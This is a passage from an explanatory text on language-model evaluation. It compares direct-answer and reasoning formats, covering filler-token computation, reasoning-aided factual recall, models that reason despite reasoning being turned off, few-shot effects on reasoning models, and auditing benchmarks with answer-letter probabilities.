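A reasonable objection to all these comparisons is that writing 500 tokens before answering takes far more computation than picking a letter at once, so a model that does it has an advantage whatever the tokens contain. Sprague and colleagues suggest that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by running several direct-answer prompts and combining the results.

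Whether the comparison should hold computation equal depends on its purpose. Someone who wants the most accurate answer will use the extra computation if it helps. Someone sorting millions of short messages may care more about accuracy for a given amount of computation. Both scores are useful, because a direct-answer score measures what a model can do with very little computation per question and a score with reasoning measures what it can do with more.

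Newer models can make some use of extra computation on its own, although the dots in the LaMDA experiment suggested it was useless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had it answer. Compared with reasoning off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler factual questions built from templates.

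The model might have done better just because it was in its reasoning mode, for which it had more training. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues also ran it with the filler sentence written only once. It did worse than with the long filler, so at least part of the gain came from the extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but longer filler made the results worse, and no amount matched real reasoning.

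The LaMDA and Gemini results don't really conflict. LaMDA wasn't trained to reason before answering, its rows of dots were short, and school mathematics depends more on intermediate results than recalling a name does.

### Recall without reasoning

Direct answers can understate what a model can recall, even though factual recall seems to suit the format best because a question such as who painted a picture has no steps to work through. Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and reasoning improved recall for all three models on both sets of questions.

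Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its attempts, pass@1 is 5%, but pass@10 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A high pass@k at a large k shows that the model can produce the fact at least occasionally. Users normally see only one answer, so pass@k is a better measure of what a model has stored than of how reliable it is. Reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. It also improved single-answer accuracy, but often by less.

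About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the rest gained no more from reasoning, so breaking questions into steps probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The models mostly used their reasoning to list possible answers and related facts. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the remaining list before the question with reasoning turned off. Adding this short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k.

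Reasoning can help a model recall facts, but it can also lead to wrong answers, which were more common when the reasoning contained false facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examines whether models fail on facts because they haven't stored them or because they can't retrieve them. It reports that models trained to reason could recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was below 20%. The difference is consistent with reasoning mainly helping retrieval, although the models may also have worked out some of the answers.

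The benefit can also be small. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason before they answer. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The phrase did not help the models on MATH. Their developers had probably trained them to reason more thoroughly about mathematics than about facts.

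A direct-answer score on factual questions therefore measures immediate recall. It is a cautious estimate of what a model knows and may be too low by different amounts for different models. When Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, the weakest gained the most from reasoning, relative to its score without reasoning.

### Models that reason when told not to

To compare direct answers with reasoning on a recent model, a tester has to stop it from reasoning, and turning off its reasoning setting doesn't always do that. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. They checked whether each response contained only an answer. If it didn't, another language model judged whether the extra text included a real step of reasoning. People who labelled a sample of responses agreed with the judge model 98.8% of the time.

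Turning off a model's reasoning mode often moved the reasoning into the visible reply. With the mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open questions. The models did this less on multiple-choice questions and least on yes-or-no questions. When Lei and colleagues added possible answers to the same questions, the models were much more likely to give only an answer.

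They also tried stricter instructions to write nothing but the answer. In the five models whose reasoning mode could be turned off completely, this raised the share of answer-only responses to open questions from near zero to about 40%. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points, while accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable.

A score labelled "non-thinking" in a model report may therefore come from responses that contain plenty of reasoning. Comparing it with a "thinking" score can make reasoning look less valuable than it is. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can avoid this problem by limiting the model to one token or by reading the probabilities of the answer letters. Open-ended questions have no equally simple remedy, so the tester has to check the responses for reasoning.

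### Examples can hurt reasoning models

Solved examples helped base models because they showed what kind of answer to give. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, may do better without them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on one of the first open reasoning models, lists sensitivity to prompts as a limitation. Few-shot prompts "consistently" made the model's performance worse, so DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem and the output format and leave out examples. The report's results table still includes a three-shot score for DROP, the reading test that OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

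The model's training may explain this. DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by giving a base model problems and rewarding it for correct final answers in the right layout. Each prompt briefly described the layout and gave one problem, with no solved examples. A prompt with five solved problems looks quite different, and if the examples give answers without reasoning, they also show the model a style of answering that its training discouraged.

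*Absurd World* (2026) reports results for a later version of DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that keep or deliberately change the rules of everyday situations. The model solved all of them without examples and between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. But most of the other models also did worse with examples, including ones that weren't trained as reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

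The examples in these puzzles may themselves have been confusing, so the drop doesn't prove that examples harm reasoning models in particular. Still, it shows that a few-shot prompt is no longer a safe default, because adding examples to help a modern model may lower its score.

### Testing without written reasoning on purpose

Some researchers now use direct answers to measure what a model can do without writing anything first. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) examines Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass, along with open models used the same way. Its questions include 738 items from real tasks. The researchers divided these into items solvable in one pass and items that need reasoning, with help from a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B.

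All the models did well on the items they could solve in one pass. On items that need reasoning, models with 27 billion parameters got 62–70% right, and models with 4 or 9 billion got 53–60%. Every model scored 21 to 38 points lower on the reasoning items than on the one-pass items. An overall score would hide this gap, just as an MMLU average hides the effect of reasoning on calculation.

The researchers then tested whether it helps to start from a model trained to reason. They compared two versions of each of the smaller decision models, Kev-4B and Kev-9B, one built on an ordinary model and the other on a reasoning model. The Kev-4B versions scored 87.2% and 87.4% on the real tasks, and both Kev-9B versions scored 90.1%, so the reasoning training made almost no difference when the model couldn't write out its reasoning.

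The format can hide gains from training models to reason at length, which is one of its most important limitations for current models. DeepSeek's training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the model's responses grew much longer. If the Kev results also hold for other models, a direct-answer test before and after such training could show almost no progress.

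A direct-answer test also gives a rough measure of what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. This is useful to know because, without a written chain of thought, people lose one way to see how the model may have reached an answer and to find where it went wrong.

Direct answers can also be a tool for checking the questions. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, took 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. They let three instruction-tuned models produce a single token and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. Apart from the probability of the chosen letter, they measured how evenly the model spread the rest over the other three:

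$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 3}$$

Here p₁ to p₃ are the probabilities of the three letters other than the model's answer, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.70. If B, C and D have 0.10 each, the measure is 1, its highest value. If B has 0.28 and the other two have 0.01 each, it is about 0.27, because B has most of the remaining probability.

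On ARC and CommonsenseQA, the models gave most of their chosen answers a probability close to 1, while on MMLU and HellaSwag the probabilities were more widely spread. The measure is useful only for whole benchmarks, because the models agreed little on which questions had several strong alternatives to the chosen answer.

Song and Park looked for individual faulty questions by replacing the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. They marked a question for a person to check if models still got it wrong. The cause could be a mistake in the answer key, an unclear question or a problem with the replacement. Such checks are worthwhile because the reviewers for MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answers among its questions from MMLU.

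### Choosing the right test

Few-shot direct answering works well for comparing how much factual knowledge different base models can recall immediately, without reasoning first. It works best when each question needs a single fact and the answer options or the list of accepted answers are good. A tester who wants to find out everything a model has stored should also let it reason, and perhaps sample several answers.

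Few-shot direct-answer prompting also works well for tracking one base model through pretraining, because the tests take little compute and the prompt stays the same. It becomes much less useful once developers start training the model to reason, because a flat direct-answer score could then mean either that the training isn't working or that the test can't measure what the model has learned.

The format is the right choice for measuring what a model can do in one pass, such as when testing systems that have to decide quickly or studying abilities that don't depend on written steps. The tester has to make sure that the model answers directly, and should report results separately for questions that need several steps.

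The format poorly predicts how well a deployed assistant will do its job. People usually ask an assistant open questions without solved examples, and many assistants reason or use tools before they reply. A multiple-choice test that allows reasoning matches only part of this use, and Wang and colleagues note that MMLU-Pro may miss abilities that open-ended answers would show. To measure what users will get, a tester has to run the assistant on the kind of work users give it, with the instructions, reasoning settings and tools it will have when they use it.
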